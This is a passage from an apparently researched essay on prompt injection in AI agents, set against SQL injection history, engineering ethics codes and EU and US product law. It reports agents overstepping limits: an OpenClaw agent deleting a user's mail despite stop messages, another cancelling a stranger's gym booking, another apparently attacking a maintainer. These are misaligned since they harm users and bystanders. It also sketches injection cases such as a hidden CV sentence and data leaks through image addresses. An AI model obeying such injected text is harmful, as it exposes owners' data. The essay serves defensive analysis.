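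Criminals have had easier ways to get what prompt injection could get them. One group collected login details for AI services from more than 30,000 configuration files that developers had accidentally left on the open internet. Separately, a flaw exposed the prompts and keys on roughly 300,000 servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models. Criminals who can collect keys in bulk have little reason to send emails that try to manipulate somebody's AI assistant. As companies close these routes, prompt injection may become more attractive.

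All this suggests that the true number of victims is higher than the known number, but other errors inflate the count. Security companies attract customers by publicising threats, researchers build a reputation by finding them, and journalists may report a demonstration as an attack. Reports also count malicious downloads, jailbreaks and stolen credentials as prompt injection. If the published cases were sorted carefully, more would be dropped than would turn out to be worse than described.

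### Whether a good record should reassure anyone

In an essay in late 2025, Johann Rehberger, who has reported many of these flaws, gave a reason to distrust the good record. He borrowed the phrase "normalisation of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the seven people aboard in January 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. The shuttle returned safely each time, and NASA's managers gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable, until the seals failed on a cold morning.

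Rehberger thinks that companies are making the same mistake with language models. They know a model's output is unreliable and that an attacker may have influenced it, but they connect it to real systems anyway. When nothing terrible happens, they drop a confirmation step or add another tool, and the next team starts from the new arrangement. On this view, the 17 products on Willison's list resemble the damaged seals, since each showed a real danger but did no known harm.

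Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security who contributes to the software security group OWASP, said at a conference in June 2026 that most organisations "are deploying agents faster than they can govern them" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). He added that lists of approved commands had sometimes made attacks easier, because the agent already had permission to run everything the attacker needed.

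Years of use without known harm are some evidence that a product is safe. How strong that evidence is depends heavily on whether users would have noticed the harm.

Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that serious thefts through a certain assistant happen once a year or once in ten years, on average. If the higher rate were right, the chance of three years without a theft would be about 5 per cent. If the lower rate were right, it would be about 74 per cent. After three quiet years, the probability of the higher rate should therefore fall from 50 per cent to

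5 / (5 + 74) ≈ 6 per cent.

Now suppose that people notice only one theft in ten. The chance of hearing of no thefts in three years is then 74 per cent at the higher rate and 97 per cent at the lower one, so hearing of none lowers the probability of the higher rate only to 43 per cent. That is weak evidence, whereas in the first case hearing of none should almost settle the matter.

A customer will probably see an unwanted purchase on her bank statement, but she is less likely to notice that someone has copied her mailbox. The record so far is therefore better evidence that agents rarely waste their owners' money than that they rarely leak their owners' secrets. It also covers only the agents people had at the time, so it doesn't show how safe an assistant will be once it gains access to a bank account.

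Rehberger's argument does not apply to every relaxation of the rules. Anthropic let its browser agent act without asking for confirmation after adding an automatic reviewer and finding that its own test attacks almost never worked anymore. The company based that decision on how the product behaved under attack. Another company that dropped the same confirmation step just because no customer had complained would be doing what NASA did.

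### The decade of SQL injection

David C warns that prompt injection may repeat the history of SQL injection if developers do not design their applications with prompt injection in mind. Serious harm from SQL injection came late. The hacker magazine *Phrack* described SQL injection in 1998. Four years later, one of the best-known cases was still a researcher's discovery, when Jeremiah Jacks found that anybody could extract about 200,000 customers' names and card numbers from the website of the clothing company Guess. In September 2026, four years had passed since prompt injection was publicly described.

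Major thefts using SQL injection came later. In 2009 US prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez with stealing data on more than 130 million payment cards from Heartland Payment Systems and other companies, in attacks that began with SQL injection. In 2015 attackers used it to take the personal details of nearly 157,000 customers of TalkTalk, a British telecoms company. Anyone who had judged the danger of SQL injection by the losses in its first four years would have badly underestimated it.

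David C says better defaults have since made SQL injection rare in websites. It still occurs elsewhere. In 2023 a criminal group used a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

Prompt injection is more worrying than SQL injection in one respect, because developers of AI applications have no equivalent of parameterised queries. Those were available for most of that bad decade, though many developers did not use them. A more hopeful difference is that Microsoft could close EchoLeak for every customer at once, whereas millions of website owners each had to correct their own code.

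The history is not a clear argument for refusing to build. Few people would now say that shops should have stayed off the web until 2010, because online shopping was worth a great deal even with the thefts. But shops could have used parameterised queries to sell the same goods online without leaving their databases open, just as Cline could have sorted its bug reports with an assistant that could not run commands.

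## What professional codes ask of developers

The developer who decides whether a bug-sorting assistant may run commands usually works for an employer who wants it finished. Professional societies publish codes of ethics for developers in that position. The three codes discussed here all predate the discovery of prompt injection, but each has clauses about systems that might hurt people.

### The clauses on declining work

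The 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, comes closest to Willison's advice that developers must sometimes say no. Principle 2.9 states that systems should be "robustly and usably secure" and that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". The word "may" leaves the decision to the developer. The principle also recommends monitoring and patching after release, because threats change. A company that releases a browser agent and keeps repairing it could therefore also cite principle 2.9.

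Principle 2.5 is firmer. It requires "extraordinary care" with machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, developers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Anthropic and OpenAI could argue that they meet this condition because they keep attacking their own agents and retraining them, but a company that tested its assistant only once, before launch, could not make that argument.

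Under principle 1.2 of the ACM code, harm includes the unjustified "destruction or disclosure of information", so a leaked mailbox counts even if nobody is physically hurt. Under the same principle, professionals must report signs of risk, and if their leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. ACM warns them to assess the risk carefully first, because a misguided report can also do harm. Under principle 2.6, a professional's ethical judgement "should be the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment".

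The most useful clause is in the *Code of Ethics* that the IEEE Computer Society and ACM wrote for software engineers in 1999. It requires engineers to "approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe", that it passes appropriate tests and that it does not diminish privacy. An engineer who is unsure must therefore withhold approval, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the software approved. The code also forbids managers to ask for anything inconsistent with it or to punish people for raising ethical concerns.

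The National Society of Professional Engineers writes its code of ethics for American engineers in every field. Under the code, an engineer whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. She must not complete, sign or seal plans that fall short of applicable engineering standards. If the client insists, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

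That last duty applies only if a standard exists. At the LangChain webinar in 2023, Kojin Oshiba of Robust Intelligence asked whether guidelines or regulation might help against prompt injection. Willison replied that it was hard to spread best practices "when we don't know what those best practices are yet". Researchers have since published design patterns, but ignoring them does not breach an engineering standard.

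### Whom the codes bind

ACM addresses its code to all computing professionals but can discipline only its members. Under ACM's 2022 enforcement procedure, a complaint must normally arrive within 180 days, and the chair of the ethics committee can decline to pursue it. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and ACM keeps most of the proceedings confidential. Developers don't need to belong to ACM to work, so an expelled member could still build another email assistant. The software engineering code applies to anyone who claims to be or hopes to become a software engineer, but it names no body to enforce it.

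Reading a code may not change what people do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave ethical scenarios to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Telling participants to consider the code had no observable effect on their answers. The experiment did not test what happens when a developer shows the code to a manager who wants her to sign something.

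Licensed engineers face stronger enforcement. In *A Comparison between the NSPE Code of Ethics and the Board Rules*, Pitts (2024) writes that Oklahoma's licensing board mainly makes sure that engineers are qualified and enforces the law on how they practise. Such boards apply their own state's rules, which are separate from NSPE's code, and can take away an engineer's licence.

Software engineering nearly became part of this system. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers, according to NSPE (2018), and a national exam followed in 2013. But FBPE, Florida's licensing board, reported that only 81 candidates had asked to take the exam in about five years. NCEES, the council that runs the exams, stopped offering it after April 2019.

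The lack of a licence weakens a developer's refusal. A building authority normally will not accept structural plans without a licensed engineer's seal, so an engineer can delay construction by withholding hers. A company needs no such seal to release an email assistant, so a developer who withholds approval has only as much power as her employer has given her.

### An assistant that replies unattended

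Suppose a manager asks a developer for an assistant that reads every message the company receives and sends replies without anyone checking them. The table lists, in order, the steps she might take and the closest clause for each. "Required" means that a code makes the step mandatory, whether or not anyone would enforce it.

| Step | Closest clause | Required or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Know the attack | ACM 2.2 and 2.6: stay competent and disclose any gap in expertise | Required |
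| State the worst case | IEEE Computer Society 1.04: disclose potential danger to users or the public | Required, though plain wording is advice |
| Offer a safer design | ACM 2.9: design secure systems | Advice; no clause demands a counter-proposal |
| Record who accepts the risk | IEEE Computer Society 3.01 and 3.11: have trade-offs accepted, and document problems | Required, though naming a person is advice |
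| Escalate | ACM 1.2: report signs of risk; NSPE II.1.a: notify others if overruled | Required, but with no fixed end point |
| Decline to approve | IEEE Computer Society 1.03: approve only with a well-founded belief in safety | Required without that belief |
| Resign or report outside | NSPE III.2.b: notify authorities and withdraw | Required in narrow cases, otherwise a matter of conscience |

A developer's first duty, which arises before any disagreement with her employer, is to tell the employer if she realises that she lacks the expertise for a project. The employer can then give her time to learn, find somebody else or drop the project. Willison told RedMonk that someone who did not understand prompt injection might "just build Marvin" if he asked them to.

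She can find the worst case by using David C's test and imagining the attacker operating the assistant's tools directly. She might then write a warning that her manager can act on without technical knowledge: "Anyone who emails us may be able to make the assistant send them other people's messages in our name, and we may never find out."

She should also mention what could go wrong without an attacker, especially if a manager proposes to make the new assistant safe by telling it to be careful. In February 2026 Summer Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she agreed. Her inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to save space and lost the instruction to wait. It began deleting her mail and continued, despite her messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer (Willison, 2026, *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*).

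Developers should not soften the warning because of commercial pressure. In NSPE's *Software Design Testing*, the Board of Ethical Review considers an imaginary engineer whose software will help run nuclear and water facilities. The software passes every current test but might fail a draft standard that is about to appear. More testing would take at least six months and cost the company a lot of money. The board decided that the engineer must explain why the tests are needed and recommend them, without letting the money or the delay affect the recommendation. The company would then weigh everything and decide. Likewise, the developer should not play down the risk of the email assistant because a competitor has already launched one. Her manager may raise the competitor's launch as a consideration and can take responsibility for doing so.

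The safer design she offers could be as simple as an assistant that drafts emails for a person to send. Willison told RedMonk that he thinks it rude in any case to send a bot-written email without reading it first. She should avoid proposing dozens of cryptic approval prompts a day, since the ACM discourages security precautions that are too confusing or that hinder legitimate use.

She may also find that the company does not need an assistant. Baumer and Silberman (2011), in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, suggest asking whether a low-tech approach would work as well, whether the technology might do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve, and whether it solves only a version of the problem that suits computers rather than the problem itself. If most messages are about opening hours, a better web page might deal with them.

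If the manager still wants the original version, the developer should record the danger, the safeguards the manager rejected, and who made the decision. The IEEE Computer Society requires that the employer and client understand and accept significant trade-offs, and that these be "available for consideration by the user and the public". A private memo therefore meets only part of the requirement. The manager's signature also doesn't make the software safe or give the developer a well-founded belief that it is.

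She can next go to the security team, the privacy officer or her manager's boss. How far she must go is unclear. NSPE's board considered the case of an engineer who told a town supervisor about a danger to the public. The supervisor promised to look into it, but the engineer saw nothing happen. The board wrote that there is "no black and white standard" for such cases.

When the manager asks her to sign off, she has to decide whether she believes, on good grounds, that the assistant is safe. It is hard to see what those grounds would be for the version he asked for. Even Anthropic, whose browser agent did well in testing, advises customers to keep it away from other people's personal information. She might reasonably approve the same software for a new mailbox that receives only restaurant bookings and holds nothing private. If she refuses, she should do so openly. Working slowly in the hope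 that the project dies would be dishonest and would leave her manager unaware of the risk.

No code is likely to require a developer to resign over an application that answers email in an ordinary office mailbox. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered the case of a defence company engineer who kept objecting to a subcontractor's work until his managers put him on three months' probation. The board thought he had a right to keep objecting but no duty to, because the dispute concerned wasted money and not public safety. In an earlier case, the board found that engineers who believed a product was unsafe were justified in refusing to work on it, although it expected them to lose their jobs. The developer's position would be closer to theirs if the mailbox belonged to a hospital, where a false reply could affect a patient's treatment. Before reporting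 anything outside the company, she would need to know whether the law protects her.

### Four kinds of refusal, and who can make them

"Refusing to build" may mean refusing to build the system at all (ACM clause 2.9), to release it (ACM 2.5), to approve it (the software engineering code's 1.03) or to take part in the project (ACM 2.6). A developer can consistently refuse one of these without refusing the others. For example, she might build the manager's assistant as a prototype and run it on invented mail, but refuse to connect it to a real mailbox. The test would give her and the manager better evidence than an argument would.

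An employee can refuse to approve the assistant or to work on it, but her manager can usually give the job to a colleague. A contractor is most free to refuse before signing, when she would lose only the fee. Once she signs, she may owe the client a finished product, so she should raise the risk of prompt injection while they are still agreeing on what it will do.

Security teams can refuse on behalf of a whole organisation, but usually this only stops staff from using a product. The security company Sophos advises that OpenClaw can run safely only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data, and tells organisations to enforce this or block the software. A company that makes agents can go further and withhold the product from all its customers. The codes hold executives personally responsible for that choice. NSPE points out that real people set a business's policies, and ACM gives leaders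 greater responsibility.

A free software developer has no manager to overrule him, but he soon loses the power to stop a project by refusing to work on it. Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw in late November 2025. Less than three months later, as Willison noted, it had 600 contributors, and Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation. Anyone with a copy could have continued the project without him. His best chance to limit the harm was at the start, when he chose what the software could access by default.

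### Whether objections change products

Developers often lack the power to act on their concerns. Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had identified themselves. Job insecurity and employers' incentives limited what practitioners could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not get a concern resolved.

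Large groups have done better. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies. These employees objected to the product's purpose. An engineer who asks for a safer version of a product her company wants is asking for less and may find it easier to succeed.

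Outsiders who objected to particular flaws had mixed results, even when the companies had seen that the attack worked. In 2023 a researcher showed that a shared document could make Google's chatbot Bard leak a user's earlier conversation through an image address, and Google fixed the flaw. Willison told RedMonk that ChatGPT could leak data in a similar way, and that OpenAI had repeatedly declined to treat this as a problem.

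### "Someone else will build it"

The manager may tell the developer that her refusal is pointless because a colleague will do the work. Bernard Williams discussed a similar argument in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and he learns that if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's integrity, because it makes him equally responsible for what he does and what he fails to prevent.

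Even someone who cares only about results need not accept the manager's conclusion. Let *H* be the expected harm if the developer builds the assistant, *r* the chance that somebody else builds it if she refuses, and *H′* the expected harm from that person's version. Her refusal then prevents harm of

*H* − *rH′*.

Suppose the application's expected harm, *H*, is $200,000 a year, and the chance that someone else will build it if the developer refuses, *r*, is 90 per cent. If the other version would be just as dangerous, refusing prevents $20,000 of expected harm a year. If a careless colleague would build a version with an expected harm of $300,000 a year, refusing adds $70,000 of expected harm a year.

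The manager's argument is therefore strongest when the developer would make the product much safer than the colleague who would replace her, which she can do only if the manager lets her. If he has already rejected every safeguard she proposed, her version will be about as dangerous as her colleague's, and staying on the project achieves little. If he would accept strict limits from her but not from her colleague, she has a good reason to stay and build the restricted version.

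Replacements can also be safer than the original. After OpenClaw became popular, other people quickly produced smaller programs of the same kind, including NanoClaw, which was built with more care. Willison reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was wary of running OpenClaw but liked the look of NanoClaw. Its core was about 4,000 lines long, short enough for him to understand, and it ran everything in isolated containers by default.

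A related excuse is that each developer contributes too little to matter. One person writes the email connector, another the web search, and neither builds the whole dangerous assistant. Jonathan Glover answered this in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every villager instead. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers still go hungry. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that a person who knowingly takes part in what a group does is accountable for it, even if the result would have been the same without that person.

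Kutz's principle applies to the developer who knows that her connector will complete the manager's assistant. It barely applies to someone who publishes a general email connector for strangers to use, though she could still warn them. Even if a colleague would approve the assistant, the developer cannot honestly do so if she thinks it is unsafe, because by approving it she states that she herself believes it is safe.

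### Users who choose the risk

A developer might instead argue that adults may take risks with their own data. Willison, for example, had not been brave enough to install OpenClaw at the end of January 2026, but within days he was running it on his Mac inside Docker, software that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. He understood the danger and reduced it before accepting the remaining risk, so it would be hard to say that a developer wronged him by supplying the program.

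Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune (2026) that people could give OpenClaw more authority than they realised. The agent decides when to use its skills and how to combine them, so a small mistake over permissions can have large consequences.

Better information would not protect people who never chose to accept the risk. In August 2026 an OpenClaw agent, trying to get its owner a place at an Australian gym, found that the booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It then cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the waiting list. In February another OpenClaw agent apparently published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a popular charting library, after he rejected its code. Some readers suspected that a person had told it to. Neither case involved prompt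 injection, but in both the person running the agent had accepted the risk and someone else was harmed.

The same was true of the developers who received the altered version of Cline's program, which installed OpenClaw on their computers. They had chosen to trust Cline, but according to a Grith blog post quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), they ended up with a second agent they had "never evaluated, never configured, and never consented to".

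ACM makes a similar point about data in one of its teaching cases. Quinn, a fictional medical researcher, wants to publish a tool that links anonymous genetic results, diagnoses and social media posts. Everyone in the data sets had opted in, but ACM concludes that they "could not be expected to anticipate the risk" of this new use. People who wrote to the manager's company before it had an assistant are in the same position, because they agreed to let its staff read their messages but never agreed to let in a program that a stranger might take over.

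The company could add a notice to its contact page and let people opt out. That might be enough for a shop whose customers can call instead. A patient who needs to send her hospital a list of symptoms cannot easily go elsewhere, so her decision to write would be weak evidence that she accepts the risk. The hospital could keep her messages in a separate mailbox that the assistant cannot open.

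## What the law requires

A developer who refuses to approve an unattended email assistant has a stronger case if releasing it would be illegal. Three EU laws bear on software with known weaknesses, though most of their relevant rules had not taken effect by early December 2026. In the United States, judges would mostly have to adapt rules from earlier cases about tugboats, cars and swimming pools.

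The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), determines who compensates people harmed by defective products and counts software as a product. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attacks, but the EU has postponed this requirement in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates.

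| EU rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting attacks and severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: security of products | From 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | To products first sold or used after 8 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products |

### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

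The European Commission's guidance on the act, published in July 2026, is not binding but shows how the Commission interprets the law. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the act covers software that people download or install, but usually not software they access remotely. It therefore probably covers Anthropic's Chrome extension but not a chatbot on a website. The same assistant, with access to the same mailbox, could fall under the act only when its owner uses the installed version.

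The act covers the extension even though its model runs on Anthropic's servers, because it also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs in order to work. Under the Commission's *CRA draft guidance* of March 2026, a small company that licenses another company's model would instead treat the model as an outside component and check that it does not make the whole product insecure.

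OpenClaw is largely exempt from the act as long as nobody makes money from it. A foundation that maintains free software for commercial use may have lighter duties, and regulators cannot fine it. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw must meet the full requirements for that product.

### Whether prompt injection is a "known exploitable vulnerability"

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell their products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" where their risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. It is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions".

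On a broad reading, every agent that reads strangers' text has such a vulnerability, and everyone in the industry knows it, so nobody could lawfully sell such an agent. The word "susceptibility" supports this reading, and the law firm CMS's *AI in every product* describes indirect prompt injection as a vulnerability that typically arises when a company integrates a model into its product.

On a narrow reading, only a particular flaw such as EchoLeak counts as a known vulnerability. EchoLeak had its own entry in the public catalogue, and Microsoft could fix it. The *CRA draft guidance* gives this reading some support. It treats a vulnerability as known if, for example, it appears in a public database or a researcher has reported it to the manufacturer. It also accepts that manufacturers cannot eliminate risk, which would make little sense if any remaining weakness barred a sale.

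The most plausible reading lies between these two and depends on what an attacker could do with the weakness in a given product. With the same model in both versions of Marvin, a stranger's email can at worst distort a summary in the one rebuilt with CaMeL, but may be able to make the unrestricted one send out the whole mailbox. The unrestricted assistant has an exploitable vulnerability even if nobody has published the exact words of an attack. No court can have ruled on this yet, because the requirement does not apply until December 2027.

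A browser agent that relies on filters is a harder case. If its maker's tests found no successful attacks, the maker could reasonably argue that it knew of no practical way to exploit the agent. That argument would fail once a researcher sent the company a working attack. Attacks the company discovers itself also count as known, including every successful attack that OpenAI's GPT-Red finds on a product. The act also requires regular and effective testing, so a company cannot avoid this problem by not testing.

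### Why a warning or a business case is not enough

Companies that release agents and manage the risk usually weigh the remaining risk against the product's benefits, but the act gives them less freedom to do so. Orrick reports that manufacturers must measure the remaining risk against the legal standard, whatever their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available safeguards are inadequate, they may have to change the product's "design, functionality or intended purpose". This is the closest the act comes to a duty to refuse, and it applies to a particular version of a product.

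Manufacturers must also tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks, but a warning cannot make up for a bad design. In *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK gives the example of a control system whose maker tells customers to use it only on trusted networks. The maker must still make the system check who is giving it commands.

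By the same reasoning, Anthropic could not rely only on advising users to keep the Chrome extension away from other people's personal information, because it has also promoted the extension for drafting email replies. Its argument would be stronger if the extension blocked webmail sites.

The act does allow a company to release unfinished software that does not comply, for as long as testing requires, if a visible sign marks it as non-compliant. Anthropic's pilot with 1,000 volunteers would fit this exception fairly well, but a "preview" that every paying customer could use indefinitely would not.

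Products sold before 11 December 2027 need to meet the security requirements only if their makers substantially modify them after that date. The *CRA draft guidance* gives the example of a program that organises emails and messages and then gains the ability to make automated decisions about them. Giving a chatbot the ability to send email would probably also count as a substantial modification. The draft would have required the whole modified product to comply, but Orrick reports that the final guidance does not require this for older products.

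The reporting duty already covers older products. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also tell affected users. The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so a researcher's demonstration does not trigger it. These reports should eventually improve the poor record of real attacks, though they will miss attacks that nobody notices.

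### Who pays under European law

Under the Product Liability Directive, individuals can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Claims over products already on the market generally stay under the older rules.

The directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. If a hostile web page makes an agent delete somebody's family photographs, that person may have a claim. They probably have no claim if the agent sends a copy of their mailbox to a thief, because copying doesn't destroy or corrupt the data. According to the directive's preamble, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not create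 liability by themselves. The directive therefore mostly excludes data theft, the most characteristic harm from prompt injection.

Victims of a leak would have to rely on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation must prove its security was appropriate, though a successful attack does not prove that it was inadequate. The court also held that a victim's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage. The defendant would usually be the company that connected the assistant to its mail, not the developer who sold the assistant.

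Where the directive applies, several of its rules favour the victim. The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, or use its terms of service to exclude liability to the victim. A court can order it to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its internal attack tests. The court must also presume that a product was defective if the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. From December 2027, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could trigger this presumption.

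A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence does not help a company that knew about a defect but could not fix it, and the industry has known about prompt injection since 2022. A company might still use the defence for an entirely new kind of attack. The victim would answer that the defect was the company's decision to let strangers' text control so much, a defect anybody could have discovered.

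The victim must still show that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect or than the law required. An agent that resists nearly every attack might meet that standard, even though nobody can guarantee its safety.

### The CV screener under the AI Act

The AI Act usually classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, but not most email assistants or browser agents. Article 15 will therefore apply to the recruiter's CV screener from December 2027, even though the screener passed both the lethal trifecta test and the Rule of Two.

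Article 15 requires such systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Hiding a sentence in a CV to raise the candidate's score is such an attempt. Safeguards must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but they need not be perfect. A developer could reasonably argue that the restricted screener described earlier complies if a person checks the evidence, but not a system that puts 50 CVs into a single prompt and automatically rejects the lowest scores.

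If the screener is also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that act's requirements can satisfy the security part of Article 15. The two sets of rules start to apply nine days apart.

### Negligence in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the EU's security requirements for software. Someone harmed by a hijacked agent would usually have to sue, and could claim that the developer was negligent, meaning that its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. A criminal's involvement does not necessarily excuse a developer that could have foreseen the crime.

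In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *PL*.

The most drastic precaution is not to connect the agent at all, and its burden is the benefit people lose. In the earlier invented example, an assistant saved its owner 40 hours a year, worth $2,000. For a lawyer with confidential files, the expected loss was $200,000 a year, so keeping the agent away from the mailbox would clearly be justified under Hand's formula. For the ordinary owner with better defences, the expected loss was only $200, so connecting it would be reasonable. Juries rarely do such sums, but the comparison shows why connecting the same product can be careless in one office and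 acceptable in another.

A developer cannot defend itself simply by showing that its competitors skip the same precautions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews did not hear the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

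Two legal rules can make it hard for victims of a leak to recover damages. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and federal courts generally refuse damages to people who show only that somebody might misuse their data in future. If an attacker copies someone's mailbox, the victim may therefore have no case until the attacker uses the contents.

### When no safe alternative exists

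A victim might instead claim that the product's design was defective. Many American courts follow a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under its test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design claims proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI.

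Under this test, a victim could propose an alternative design even if nobody knows how to build a model that resists every injection. The alternative could be the same model with fewer powers, such as an assistant that sends mail only to approved recipients. Every workable restricted design that researchers publish therefore makes an unrestricted one harder to defend.

The developer would reply that a restricted agent is a different product. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a passenger injured in a Volkswagen van argued that an ordinary car would have protected her better. The court rejected the comparison because the van's short front gave it the extra space that people bought it for. Evidence of how useful an agent remains once restricted could decide this dispute. Secure-CUA completed nearly as many tasks as an unprotected browser agent on the four websites in its tests, so on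 those sites it looks like a safer version of the same product. An assistant that could no longer do most of its work would be more like a different product, as the ordinary car was in *Dreisonstok*.

If there is no safer alternative, the seller normally wins, provided it gave adequate warnings. A few courts have considered an exception for products that are too dangerous to sell at all. The Restatement's example is a prank cigar that explodes and sets fire to a man's beard. In *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), New Jersey's highest court went further. A man had hurt himself diving into a shallow above-ground pool with a slippery vinyl bottom. The court held that a jury could find the pool defective even without a safer alternative, if its risks outweighed its usefulness.

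New Jersey's legislature narrowed that rule four years later. The exception now requires, among other things, that the product be extremely unsafe and have "little or no usefulness". A useful email assistant could hardly meet that condition, even if it were easy to hijack. American product law therefore offers very little support for Willison's outright refusal, but it could strongly support a developer who proposes a safer design that does the same job.

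### The FTC and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for deceptive claims and unfair practices without waiting for a victim to sue. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC used its power against SQL injection as early as 2003, when it settled with Guess over the flaw that Jeremiah Jacks had found. The FTC said Guess had promised customers security while leaving its site exposed to a well-known attack. In 2015, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that careless security can also be an unfair practice.

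Guess could have used a simple, complete fix, but an agent's developer has no such fix. OpenAI and Anthropic have also admitted that attacks may succeed, so it would be hard to prove that they deceived consumers about that. A charge of unfairness is a more serious risk for them. Their warnings may not count for much, because consumers cannot reasonably avoid a danger they cannot judge or have not been told about.

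Congress could make claims against AI developers easier to bring. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

Some lawsuits over prompt injection concern the attacker's behaviour, not the developer's. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, for allegedly using prompt injection to extract the system's confidential instructions. A ruling on such a claim could establish that the attack is illegal without deciding what a developer must do to prevent it.

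### Standards as a measure of care

When a law requires "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, courts often consult published standards to decide what that means. A developer who ignored a well-known standard would have to explain why, though following one is not a complete defence. Buyers can make a standard binding by writing it into a contract.

David C aligned his advice on prompt injection with ETSI TS 104 223, a 2025 AI security specification from the European standards body ETSI. The specification requires developers to give an AI system only the permissions it needs. If they find a threat they cannot resolve, they must tell the organisation running the system, which must tell its users.

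OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. Its separate list for agents, published in December 2025, begins with attackers hijacking an agent's goals and recommends giving agents no more autonomy than the task requires. NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning warns that current mitigations do not give full protection. It suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model processes untrusted input and design for it, for example by using several models with different permissions.

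This agreement weakens any claim that developers don't know what counts as good practice, which was a fair complaint when Willison made it in 2023. But none of these documents sets an acceptable attack success rate. A company could follow all of them and still disagree with a court about whether its agent was safe enough.

### What protects an employee who reports a risk

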